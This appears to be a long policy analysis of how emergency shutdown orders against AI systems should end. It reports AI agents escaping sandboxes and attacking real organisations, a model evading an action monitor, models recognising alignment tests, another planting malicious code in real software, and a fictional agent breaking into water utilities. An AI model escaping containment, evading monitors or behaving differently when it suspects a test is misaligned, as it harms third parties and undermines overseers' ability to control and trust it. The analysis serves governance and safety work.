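The Homeland Security Act of 2002, which H.R. 9917 would amend, once contained the opposite default. Until July 2023, another section of the Act let the same secretary give emergency orders to chemical plants that terrorists might attack. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, an order would "vacate automatically" if its review was not complete 30 days after the petition for review, unless the secretary determined in writing that the imminent threat behind the order still existed.

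If the official did nothing, an order against a chemical plant would therefore have ended, whereas an AI company's petition under H.R. 9917 would fail. The chemical rule also depended on whether the threat still existed, so a plant that had removed the threat would have had a strong argument against a written finding that it continued.

The protection was modest, since the 30 days started only when someone petitioned, and the secretary who gave the order also decided whether the threat continued. But the secretary had to sign a statement that the danger still existed, which a court or congressional committee could later compare with the evidence. Congress had also given the chemical section a termination date, which is why that power no longer exists, whereas the power H.R. 9917 would add is permanent.

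AI may warrant different treatment from a chemical plant. Officials can inspect a plant's fences and storage tanks, but perhaps nobody fully understands why a model behaved as it did, so 30 days might be too short for a confident answer. That supports a longer period, or a finding that the danger has not yet been ruled out, but it doesn't explain why an official's silence should count against the company.

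### Shutdowns the bill might not cover

H.R. 9917 excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The bill also covers only systems that a company makes available to others. The Hugging Face breach began during such testing, with a model OpenAI had not released. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article, objects that the bill leaves out the incidents that prompted it. The sponsors could reply that the agent was no longer in a test once it attacked a real company, and a court might agree.

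The June order would also be hard to fit under the bill. Amazon's researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and there was no public evidence that the model had pursued a goal of its own. Fable 5 was three days old, so if each model counts as a separate system, it had no revenue in the previous year and would have been exempt. The secretary could change that definition by rule.

An administration worried about another such flaw might therefore use export controls again. The company could not use the bill's 48-hour petition or its 60-day route to court, and the new order could be as open-ended as the one in June.

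### The British amendment

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a shutdown power to the British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would allow regulations that let a secretary of state order the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system running in one. The secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a breach of important computer systems and that the breach posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services.

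The amendment gives the legislature a larger role than H.R. 9917 does. Within seven days of a shutdown, the secretary of state would have to give Parliament a report explaining the reasons for it and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The debate would not have to end in a vote. Ministers could put an expiry date in the regulations, but the amendment does not require one. In this respect it is weaker than Britain's existing emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act, under which emergency regulations lapse after 30 days at most.

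Unlike H.R. 9917, the amendment sets a condition for restarting. A data center could resume operations only after a post-mortem, with a report on the incident and measures to prevent a recurrence. This would give the operator a definite task, but the amendment doesn't name who decides whether the measures are good enough or set a deadline for that decision.

The task also falls on the operator of the data center, who may only rent space to the AI developer and have no way to repair the model. Removing the model might satisfy the rule and bring the building back into use for its other customers, but the amendment has no separate conditions for restoring the AI system.

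The amendment ties the right to apply to the High Court to a separate set of enforcement powers, which officials could use if they believed that an operator was breaking the rules or about to do so. The court could then cancel the requirements or order compensation. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* described a broader right, reporting that data centers could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. An operator that obeyed a shutdown order at once might have no right to apply under the amendment, and would have to rely on the ordinary courts' power to review government decisions. Giving the cooperative operator less protection seems odd and may be a drafting mistake.

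### What happened to the amendment

Eleven MPs from several parties supported Sobel's proposal. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants stricter AI regulation, worked with him on it, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The Commons debated it with many other amendments on June 16, four days after Washington's order against Anthropic. According to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, cited that order as a reason to worry about Britain's dependence on foreign technology. Another member said Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Several speakers worried at least as much about other countries' ability to switch off technology Britain uses as about Britain's lack of an off switch.

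In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment in the House of Lords, TechRadar reported in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, wrote that the peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect anyone from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

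This objection is strong against a permanent block on a foreign model. It is weaker if attackers are using a British data center, the case that Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, emphasized. A short shutdown there could give hospitals and power companies time to repair their systems, even if the attackers later found another host. The shutdown power would then have a natural end, when the repairs were finished.

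On October 19 the government proposed its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Parliament was still considering the bill on November 24, when the Commons voted on a change to one of the Lords' amendments, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026).

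### Wider emergency powers for Britain

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, has made a broader case for emergency powers. TIME reported that the think tank had 34 proposals for the UK government's long-delayed AI bill. Under these proposals, officials could compel technology companies to share information and could restrict public access to a model. Companies would have to report serious security incidents, and the government would hold regular exercises.

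Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that ministers might need to act "perhaps within hours" and could not count on laws that are 20 or 50 years old. He is probably right that lawmakers did not write those laws with AI in mind, but one of them, the Civil Contingencies Act, includes the 30-day limit and a vote in Parliament. TIME's account of the proposals mentions no time limits. A new AI law that replaced the old powers without time limits would make it easier to start an emergency and harder to end one.

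Shaffer Shane wants emergency powers because he assumes that Britain will regulate AI models less strictly than the European Union does, and that companies will therefore deploy more dangerous models, more widely, than he would like. A country that relied on emergency powers instead of ordinary regulation would probably use them more often, which makes it more important that each use has a clear end. Without one, emergency orders could gradually become the country's AI regulation.

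### The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would impose a pause by statute until a federal regulator sets safety rules. The pause therefore has a condition for ending, but no one can predict when the regulator will meet it.

Federal rules can take a long time. The Treasury Department took nearly 17 months to put its limits on investment in Chinese technology into force, and safety rules for all advanced AI would be much more complicated. A president could also control the length of the pause through the regulator, by letting the work stall to prolong it or pushing for weak rules to end it early.

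If the rules never came, Congress could end the pause only by passing another law. That would usually take 60 Senate votes and the president's signature, so a minority could keep the pause in force long after most members wanted it to end.

Supporters of the bill may see the lack of a fixed end date as an advantage, because a fixed date would let development resume before safety rules exist. Such a pause is easier to defend than an open-ended order from a cabinet secretary, since Congress would have voted for both the pause and the condition that ends it. But members might vote for a pause expecting it to last a year and find that it lasts five. A deadline for the regulator to publish draft rules would reduce that risk without setting a date for development to resume. So would a required vote in Congress if the regulator missed the deadline.

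The bill is unlikely to become law soon. The law firm Pinsent Masons doubted its prospects before Sanders introduced it. The Democratic majorities that take office in January may give it a hearing, but it would need Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature.

| Question | AI Kill Switch Act | UK amendment NC12 | Pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
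| Expiry date | None | None, though regulations could add one | No fixed date |
| Renewal | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Legislative vote | None; Congress receives a report | None required; a report within seven days and a debate | Congress votes once, when it passes the law |
| Appeal | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | High Court, but only against enforcement powers | Companies would have to challenge the statute or the regulator |
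| Duty to lift | None | None | The pause ends when the rules are set |
| Conditions for release | None | Post-mortem and preventive measures, for data centers only | Safety rules from a federal regulator |

### Critics and supporters

Most critics of H.R. 9917 object to the off switch itself. The CyberScoop article compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let other people misuse that access. The article argues that a compulsory off switch would deliberately add another weakness, in systems that banks and power grids may come to depend on. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, as Anthropic did on June 12. The bill would add more risk if it led companies to build remote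 switches into systems that customers run themselves.

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) made a similar objection more strongly. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warned that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". That overstates the power, since the secretary must first find that an incident occurred and then respond in proportion. But a system that pursues an unintended goal can meet the definition of an incident without harming anyone, and a secretary with a weak case could keep a company offline for weeks before a court ruled.

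*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) finds it dangerously unclear who would use these powers, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. It is also unclear when a shutdown would end, which matters to customers as well as developers. A hospital can plan for a week without an AI system, but it may have to replace the system if it doesn't know when service will return. The CyberScoop article predicts that foreign governments will avoid American AI agents for fear of a shutdown, and an order with no end date would give them more reason to do so.

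*Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) deals most directly with how a system returns to service after a shutdown. Maldonado argues that the June episode proved that the government has an off switch but left the conditions for "flipping it back on" unknown. She wants companies to have written notice, a chance to respond and fix the problem, defined timelines and an appeal. H.R. 9917 provides an appeal with a timetable, but it sets no timetable for the order itself and gives companies no time to fix the problem before a shutdown.

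Maldonado recommends handling a jailbreak like the one in June with the procedure that software companies already use for security flaws. Officials would tell the company about the flaw in confidence, give it a fixed period to repair it, and take stronger action only if the repair failed. Many problems would never lead to a shutdown. The procedure would be too slow for a system that was already attacking a power grid, and she accepts that a credible risk of catastrophe may justify stronger action.

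She also thinks officials should have to show that the dangerous ability is not already available in foreign models or in open-weight models, which anyone can download. The same test would be useful after a shutdown, because keeping a model offline would protect very few people if a comparable open-weight model appeared a month later.

Five organizations support H.R. 9917, and their leaders argue that a government needs a reliable way to stop a dangerous system before a crisis arrives. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said people should have "a foot ready at the brake". The sponsors cite a poll in which 86% of voters favored requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. No one quoted in their announcement discusses how long a shutdown should last.

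Supporters could reasonably object that a fixed end date might bring back a dangerous system. Suppose a model had copied itself to outside servers, and the order against it expired after 30 days while engineers were still looking for the copies. The developer would not have to switch the model back on, but it would be tempted to if it were losing millions of dollars a day. An official would need a quick way to renew the order, and a written finding could be enough, as in the expired chemical-plant rule.

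Political pressure would usually favor renewal, so an expiry date seems unlikely to produce many reckless restarts. Frazier and Klaassen cite a poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused.

The threat of an indefinite shutdown could also make AI less safe by discouraging companies from reporting incidents. H.R. 9917 gives a company 15 days to report an incident, and officials will often know only what the company tells them. Whether a model concealed something or pursued an unintended goal is partly a matter of judgment. A company that expected a shutdown of two or three weeks might report a doubtful case. If it thought it could lose its main product indefinitely, its lawyers would have a strong reason to decide that nothing reportable had happened.

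## Tests for deciding that an AI emergency is over

When the World Health Organization ended its COVID-19 emergency, it could cite falling deaths and health systems that had learned to manage the virus. Officials who want to end an AI emergency will rarely have such evidence, because dangers from AI don't fade the way epidemics usually do.

People gain immunity to a virus, but a model keeps its abilities. A model that can break into a bank in March can still do it in September, and may do it better with better tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, rated the company's Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra depended on stronger safeguards, because the ability itself was not going to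 shrink.

Nobody can recall a leaked model or count its copies, whereas health officials can count hospital admissions. The danger may also lie in a system that doesn't exist yet. If a government halts a training run, no one can test the finished model, so the evidence has to come from earlier models, and it isn't always reassuring. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behavior their developers did not intend, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

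In one respect, it is easier to judge whether an AI emergency is over than whether an epidemic is. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can usually stop it quickly and look up what it did, while nobody has a log of every infection.

Officials could use four tests to decide that an emergency is over: the incident is under control, the safeguards work, the restriction no longer reduces the risk because others have the same capability, or permanent law has replaced the emergency measures. They can use more than one test. A ban on connecting power stations to the internet might end when an attack is under control, while the order against the model that caused it stays in force until better safeguards are in place.

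### Containing the incident

Containment means that the system has stopped acting, intruders have lost their access, no copies are running elsewhere, and engineers have closed the gap that allowed the incident. Most of the evidence would come from the developer's logs. Victims could compare these with their own records, and a government cyber agency could repeat the developer's search.

Anthropic carried out a search like this after its models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. It scanned transcripts for web addresses and other signs of internet access, then had its model Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. Anthropic reported that the search found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents is a useful check on the method, but the company was searching its own records with its own model, and the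 search could have missed incidents that left other kinds of traces.

Early counts can also be far too low. The breach that OpenAI disclosed in July involved one company, Hugging Face. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. In November, California sued over at least 80 escapes from testing environments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A government that had declared the emergency over once Hugging Face was secure would have missed most of the problem.

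### OpenAI's pause in autumn 2026

OpenAI first paused some of its training in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, a significant number of jobs stayed on hold until the company had moved them to upgraded environments, starting with safety work.

Despite the upgrades, on September 20 a research model exploited a configuration error in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and gained limited internet access. This led to a second pause, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). OpenAI's kill switch had also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

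OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. It resumed because it had investigated and fixed the gap, tightened security, and barred frontier training from the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the wider system. Monitors now track everything its frontier research models do, and staff can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Teams of its own models also try to break out of the sandboxes. OpenAI did not claim that a breakout was impossible.

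These reasons are good, though limited. They are specific, and removing internet access helps even against flaws that nobody has found. But OpenAI decided for itself that they were sufficient, only weeks after its previous upgrades had fallen short. On October 22, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. METR's findings suggest that outsiders can find gaps a company has missed. They don't show that the October decision was wrong, because METR described the system as it stood in July.

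The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, had to make a similar decision that autumn, after AI agents acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. AISI paused its riskiest tests and said that before resuming them it would tighten controls on internet access, add live monitoring, and review how it designed the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on October 1 that it had made all three changes and could resume most of the work.

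Because AISI published its conditions first, outsiders could compare them with what it later did. But the list named work to complete instead of results to achieve, so an institute could meet its condition by installing live monitoring that doesn't catch much.

### Showing that safeguards work

Proof that one incident is contained does not show that safeguards will work in the next one. Evidence for that would come from deliberate attacks on the safeguards, attempts to slip bad behavior past the monitors, and records from real use. Developers run such tests themselves, but government testers could repeat them. OpenAI has also begun to give four outside groups (METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) access to its internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and publication, which a government would also need if it relied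 on the groups' findings.

No developer could meet a test that required perfect safeguards. A British government announcement from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still bypass every system's safeguards in some way. Officials would therefore have to decide how much effort a bypass should take, and several hours is not long for a determined attacker.

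Monitoring could catch some of what the safeguards miss, but it is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

In one AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards for the test. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, and AISI still considers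 monitoring useful. But a government that accepted monitoring as proof of safety would need to know how often the monitor misses something.

### Models that suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) accompanied those findings on December 2. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, a good result may not predict its behavior in ordinary use.

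Suppose, for illustration, that a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and does something dangerous in one in ten runs when it doesn't. If it never suspected a test, it would pass all of 100 test runs only about once in 38,000 tries, so a clean result would be very strong evidence that a model was not this dangerous. If it suspected a test in 96 of the 100 runs, only four would reveal its ordinary behavior, and it would pass all 100 about two times in three. Testers would then need 2,500 runs to learn as much as they had hoped to learn from 100.

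The real figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. Considering a possibility is different from believing it, and a model may behave the same way in either case, just as a careful employee reports a suspicious email even if it might be a drill. The 96% comes from one set of tests, and the rate may be lower elsewhere. But counts of stated suspicion can also be too low, since Anthropic found that the earlier Mythos 5 often recognized tests without saying so.

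It is also hard to tell whether newer models behave better because developers have trained them better or because they recognize tests more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this. Officials deciding whether to lift an order would face the same dispute, and the company would prefer the explanation that would get the order lifted.

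Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model seems to think it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 had tried to plant malicious code in software that real people used, an incident that led to the pause in AISI's tests. The researchers recreated the situation in simulations, where the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

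A failed test can justify keeping an emergency order, but a passed test is weak grounds for lifting one unless other evidence supports it. The best supporting evidence is probably a record of the model's behavior in real work, where it has fewer cues that it is being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should depend mainly on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorization, with pre-release tests as only one part.

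### When others have the same capability

Officials could also end an order once it no longer keeps a dangerous ability from attackers. Maldonado wants them to ask before a shutdown whether it would keep such an ability from attackers.

The evidence would be a comparison of the suspended model with others on the same tasks, preferably by a government institute. The suspended developer could provide figures, as Anthropic did in June, but it has an incentive to exaggerate what its rivals can do. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the gap is still about four to seven months, an order against a leading model released in June could lose much of its purpose between October and January.

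Models with similar scores aren't always equally dangerous. A closed model may be easier to use or much faster, and attackers who already have one good tool may still benefit from a second. Even a few months' delay can be worthwhile if software companies use it to fix the flaws the models can find.

This test is easiest to meet when a dangerous ability has spread everywhere, which is when the public may be least safe. Meeting it shows that a particular order has become useless, and perhaps that the government needs a different one, such as an order to help hospitals with security repairs. The test matters little for a model that its developer can't control, because one uncontrolled model doesn't make it safer to run another.

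### When permanent law has taken over

An emergency can also end because ordinary institutions are ready to handle the danger. The regulator would need rules in force, trained staff and the power to act against the specific danger that caused the emergency, so a statute alone would not be enough evidence. The legislature and the regulator could supply most of the evidence, and outside auditors could check whether companies were following the rules.

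Some permanent law already exists, including California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with both. Its risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where there is a risk that they could evade oversight. A company that assessed only its released products could comply with much of such a law while a research model escaped during training, as one did in September. Officials would therefore need to check that an existing law addresses the incident before relying on it.

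The test can also mislead in the other direction. A government may extend an emergency because the new law lacks some minor power, as the United States did for years with export controls. The new law may also copy the emergency powers so closely that little changes except the name. Neither case is much evidence of whether the danger has fallen, since permanent law reflects a judgment about who should manage a danger that may last.

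### The conditions in the superintelligence statement

In October 2025, hundreds of scientists and public figures signed a call for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would greatly outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. They wanted the ban to last until a broad consensus of scientists expected developers to build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it, according to *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI.

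OpenAI's reasons for resuming a year later were very different. It had a specific gap to fix, and its engineers could check whether they had fixed it. The signatories were concerned with systems that nobody had built, so no repair could satisfy them, and they wanted agreement from scientists and the public. OpenAI needed no one else's permission. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders decide whether safeguards have reduced a risk enough, and a board committee oversees them.

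The signatories' conditions are also much harder to meet. They don't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, who would count them, or what evidence the scientists would need to see. If a tenth of experts remained unconvinced, people would disagree about whether there was a consensus. The majority could also be wrong, especially if many of them had seen only results from tests that the models recognized as tests.

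Public support is easier to measure, at least roughly. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a post on an online forum, cites the campaign's own polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. But answers depend on question wording, and support could collapse after one accident. A legislative vote would be more stable, and voters could hold the members responsible for it.

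Supporters may not regard the difficulty as a flaw. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that the call was for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one researchers proposed in 2023. A very demanding condition is reasonable for a technology that might cause human extinction, but it would be a poor one for ending an emergency order against a model that had leaked customer data. Scientists rarely reach a consensus about any one product, so the order would probably last until the product was obsolete.

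### The burden of proof as time passes

Lawyers distinguish between the duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade the decision-maker. In an AI emergency, the developer should have to produce evidence for as long as an order lasts, because it has the logs, the weights and the engineers who understand them. It is less clear who should have to persuade the decision-maker.

In the first days, officials may have to act on one alarming report, and it is fair to expect a developer that wants its model back immediately to show why. That expectation is harder to defend after several months, when officials have had time to run their own tests and the cost to customers has grown. If officials still can't describe the remaining danger, the danger may be small or the government may not have hired enough people to assess it, and the developer shouldn't lose its product for either reason.

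A more worrying possibility is that the danger is real and the model hides it well. If the burden of proof moved to the government on a fixed date, the developer of such a model could get it back simply by waiting. A developer might also share as little as possible. One answer is to move the burden only if the developer has given officials and outside testers the access they asked for.

OpenAI has accepted much of the burden in principle, at least for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that companies should have to document safety before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured argument based on evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration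 and doubts that AI companies can yet be as rigorous as those industries. On November 30 it proposed that developers show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI left open where the first limit would be and how a developer would pass it.

Who bears the burden of proof should probably depend on what the order restricts. If millions of people used a model for six months before an incident, the government should eventually have to explain why that record isn't good enough. The developer should keep the burden when the order restricts a training run for a much more capable model, because that model has no record and waiting doesn't create one, but officials would have to say what evidence they would accept.

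### An invented case, from order to release

Suppose Congress has passed a law letting the president suspend AI models during a national emergency, and the National Emergencies Act governs how the emergency ends. On March 1, 2027, an agent running on a model from Calder, a fictional company, breaks into the control systems of three water utilities while doing an unrelated job for a customer. The president declares an emergency that day. Officials order the utilities to disconnect their control systems from the internet, and order Calder to suspend the model, preserve its weights and logs, and hand over its test results and the agent's records.

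Calder leaves the model running for a few large customers until March 4. The law sets a penalty of $1 million a day, so officials open a case for $3 million.

By March 26, the utilities and a government cyber agency have found no remaining access and no sign that the weights left Calder's servers. That satisfies the containment test, and the utilities reconnect. The suspension continues because nobody yet knows why the agent did it. A few days later, Calder's engineers trace the behavior to training that rewarded the agent for getting past obstacles. They retrain the model and add a monitor that blocks connections unrelated to its task. Officials then agree to a staged release.

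| Stage | Starts | Who can use the model | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed testing | April 5 | Calder and two outside teams, with no internet access | Testers cannot reproduce the break-in, and the monitor catches the attempts they plant |
| Partners | April 26 | 20 companies, with a log of every action | Four weeks in which the monitor misses nothing serious |
| Business customers | June 7 | Existing customers, but not for industrial control systems | Three weeks without a serious incident |
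| General release | June 28 | Everyone, with the same exclusion | None, though ordinary law still applies |

In the third week of the partner stage, the agent tries to connect to a supplier's network, and the monitor blocks it within seconds. Calder argues, correctly, that this proves the safeguard works. Officials reply, also correctly, that the agent still tends to attempt such connections. They extend the stage from four weeks to six so that outside testers can look for similar attempts in the logs. The company dislikes the delay, but a mistake during this stage would affect 20 companies that know they are part of a trial.

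In May, a foreign company releases an open-weight model with similar skills. Calder asks officials to end the order immediately because anyone can now download the same capability. They refuse because the order concerns what Calder's agent does without instructions, which the new model doesn't change. Calder would have had a much stronger case if the order had been about criminals using its model to write malicious code.

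The president then signs a proclamation ending the emergency on June 30.

### What survives the end of the emergency

On June 30, officials must stop using the emergency powers, but the National Emergencies Act makes exceptions, which lawyers call a saving clause. In the text published by govinfo, these cover unfinished actions and proceedings, earlier conduct, penalties, and any rights or duties that "matured" before the end date.

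Calder therefore still faces the $3 million case. If investigators discover in August that an employee deleted some of the logs in March, they can bring a new case. A utility owed compensation under the law for disconnecting its controls could still collect it.

The exception for unfinished actions is most naturally read as covering legal proceedings and steps that officials had already taken. Officials might argue that a suspension is itself an "action taken" that they have not concluded, but that reading would let almost any order outlast its emergency, and it fits badly with the rule that the powers must stop on the end date. Officials can avoid the argument by expressly withdrawing each order when the emergency ends.

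The clause does not mention model weights. Calder has kept the weights from before the retraining, as an emergency order required, and researchers could use them to study what went wrong. The government could argue that the duty to keep them matured in March, while Calder could answer that a continuing duty ends when the power behind it ends. For now, Calder probably has to keep the weights because of the penalty case, since a company in litigation ordinarily has to keep relevant evidence. Once the case ends, Calder might delete the weights to remove the risk of theft, or return the unsafe version to service if no other law prevents it. An agreement at the final stage of release could preserve one sealed copy for research and bar Calder from running it for customers.

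The Act also doesn't require officials to return or delete the information they collected, though they can't use the emergency power to demand more after June 30. The agent's records include private messages from Calder's customers, and the test results contain trade secrets. Other laws on government records and confidentiality would apply, but they may require officials to keep some of the material. The original order could have limited who could see the messages and set a date for deleting those not needed for the penalty case.

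The president must also send Congress a final report within 90 days of the emergency's end, in this case by September 28. The report only has to cover what the government spent.

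## How long an AI emergency should run between reviews

In the invented Calder case, the president ended the emergency after four months. If he had done nothing, the National Emergencies Act would have kept it in force until March 1, 2028, eight months after the model returned to general use.

More frequent reviews would catch that kind of neglect sooner, but they would also give legislators and officials more chances to end an emergency the country still needs. The arithmetic below shows how the two risks trade off, using illustrative numbers because nobody has measured the real ones.

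### Two mistakes a review can make

Suppose a review takes place every T months, and the danger passes at a random moment between two reviews. The next review is then T/2 months away on average, so the emergency outlasts the danger by that long on average, even if the reviewers make no mistakes.

They may also renew an emergency that is already over, out of caution or habit. Call the chance of this r, and assume it is the same at every review. The chance of at least one such renewal is r, the chance of at least two is r², and so on. Adding these up gives the average number of needless renewals, r/(1 − r), and each one costs another T months. The average overstay, meaning the time an emergency continues after the danger has passed, is therefore:

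T/2 + T × r/(1 − r)

The opposite mistake is to end an emergency while the danger continues. Call the chance of this at any one review q. The chance that the emergency stays in force through n reviews is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that it ends too early is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If the danger lasts 12 months, the emergency goes through one yearly review, four quarterly reviews or 12 monthly ones.

| Time between reviews | Average overstay if r is 90% | Average overstay if r is 50% | Chance of a wrongful lapse during a 12-month danger if q is 5% |
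|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 114 months | 18 months | 5% |
| 3 months | 28.5 months | 4.5 months | 19% |
| 1 month | 9.5 months | 1.5 months | 46% |

With r at 90%, moving from yearly to quarterly review saves about six months of overstay for each percentage point of added risk. Moving from quarterly to monthly review saves only about three weeks per point. This second move adds much of the risk of frequent review but provides less than half of the benefit.

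The two mistakes do different amounts of harm, though. If a legislature can restore a lapsed emergency within days, a 46% chance of a short gap may be better than almost nine more years of unnecessary powers. But even a 5% chance of a gap may be too high if a developer could publish a dangerous model's weights during it.

We can't determine r from the American record. Many of the emergencies that presidents renewed still involved a real danger, and nobody recorded when the danger had passed in the others.

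### Whether twelve reviews are really twelve

The formulas assume that each review is unaffected by the last one. The American emergency over opioid addiction gives some reason to doubt this. The acting health secretary declared it on October 26, 2017, under the same 90-day law as the COVID-19 health emergency. The health department's office for emergency preparedness published a renewal, about the 34th in a row, that took effect on March 17, 2026 (ASPR, 2026).

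If the danger had passed at the start and each review had a 10% chance of ending the emergency, a run that long would happen only about 3% of the time. So either the chance of renewal was higher than 90%, or the emergency was not over. The second is quite plausible. In March 2025, the National Association of Counties' *HHS renews Public Health Emergency Declaration to address national opioid crisis* reported that US overdose deaths had fallen by 25.5% in a year but still numbered about 150 a day. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. acknowledged the decline when he renewed the emergency (HHS, 2025).

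The official case for the renewals is less reassuring. ASPR says they have let the government sustain its coordination efforts. That may be true, but it would still be true if deaths fell by another half, so the same argument could support renewing the emergency indefinitely.

Frequent renewal can become routine, so shortening the time between reviews can make reviewers more likely to renew an emergency that has already ended. If monthly reviewers renewed a finished emergency 97% of the time instead of 90%, the average overstay would be slightly longer than under quarterly review at 90%. At a little over 99%, monthly review would do no better than yearly review at 90%. A busy official who signs the same form every month could easily change their behavior by these small amounts.

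Reviews are also not independent when the reviewers keep looking at the same evidence. Someone who misread a test report in March will probably misread it in April. These repeated errors make monthly review less useful but also less risky. If reviewers who got the first decision right would get all the others right too, the chance of a wrongful lapse would stay at 5% however often they met. The real chance under monthly review is probably between 5% and 46%.

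A review needs new evidence or new people. If the agency that gave an order reviews it one month and a legislature votes on it the next, the second decision is less likely to copy the first. An extra review mostly adds paperwork if neither body has learned anything since the last one.

### How quickly the evidence goes out of date

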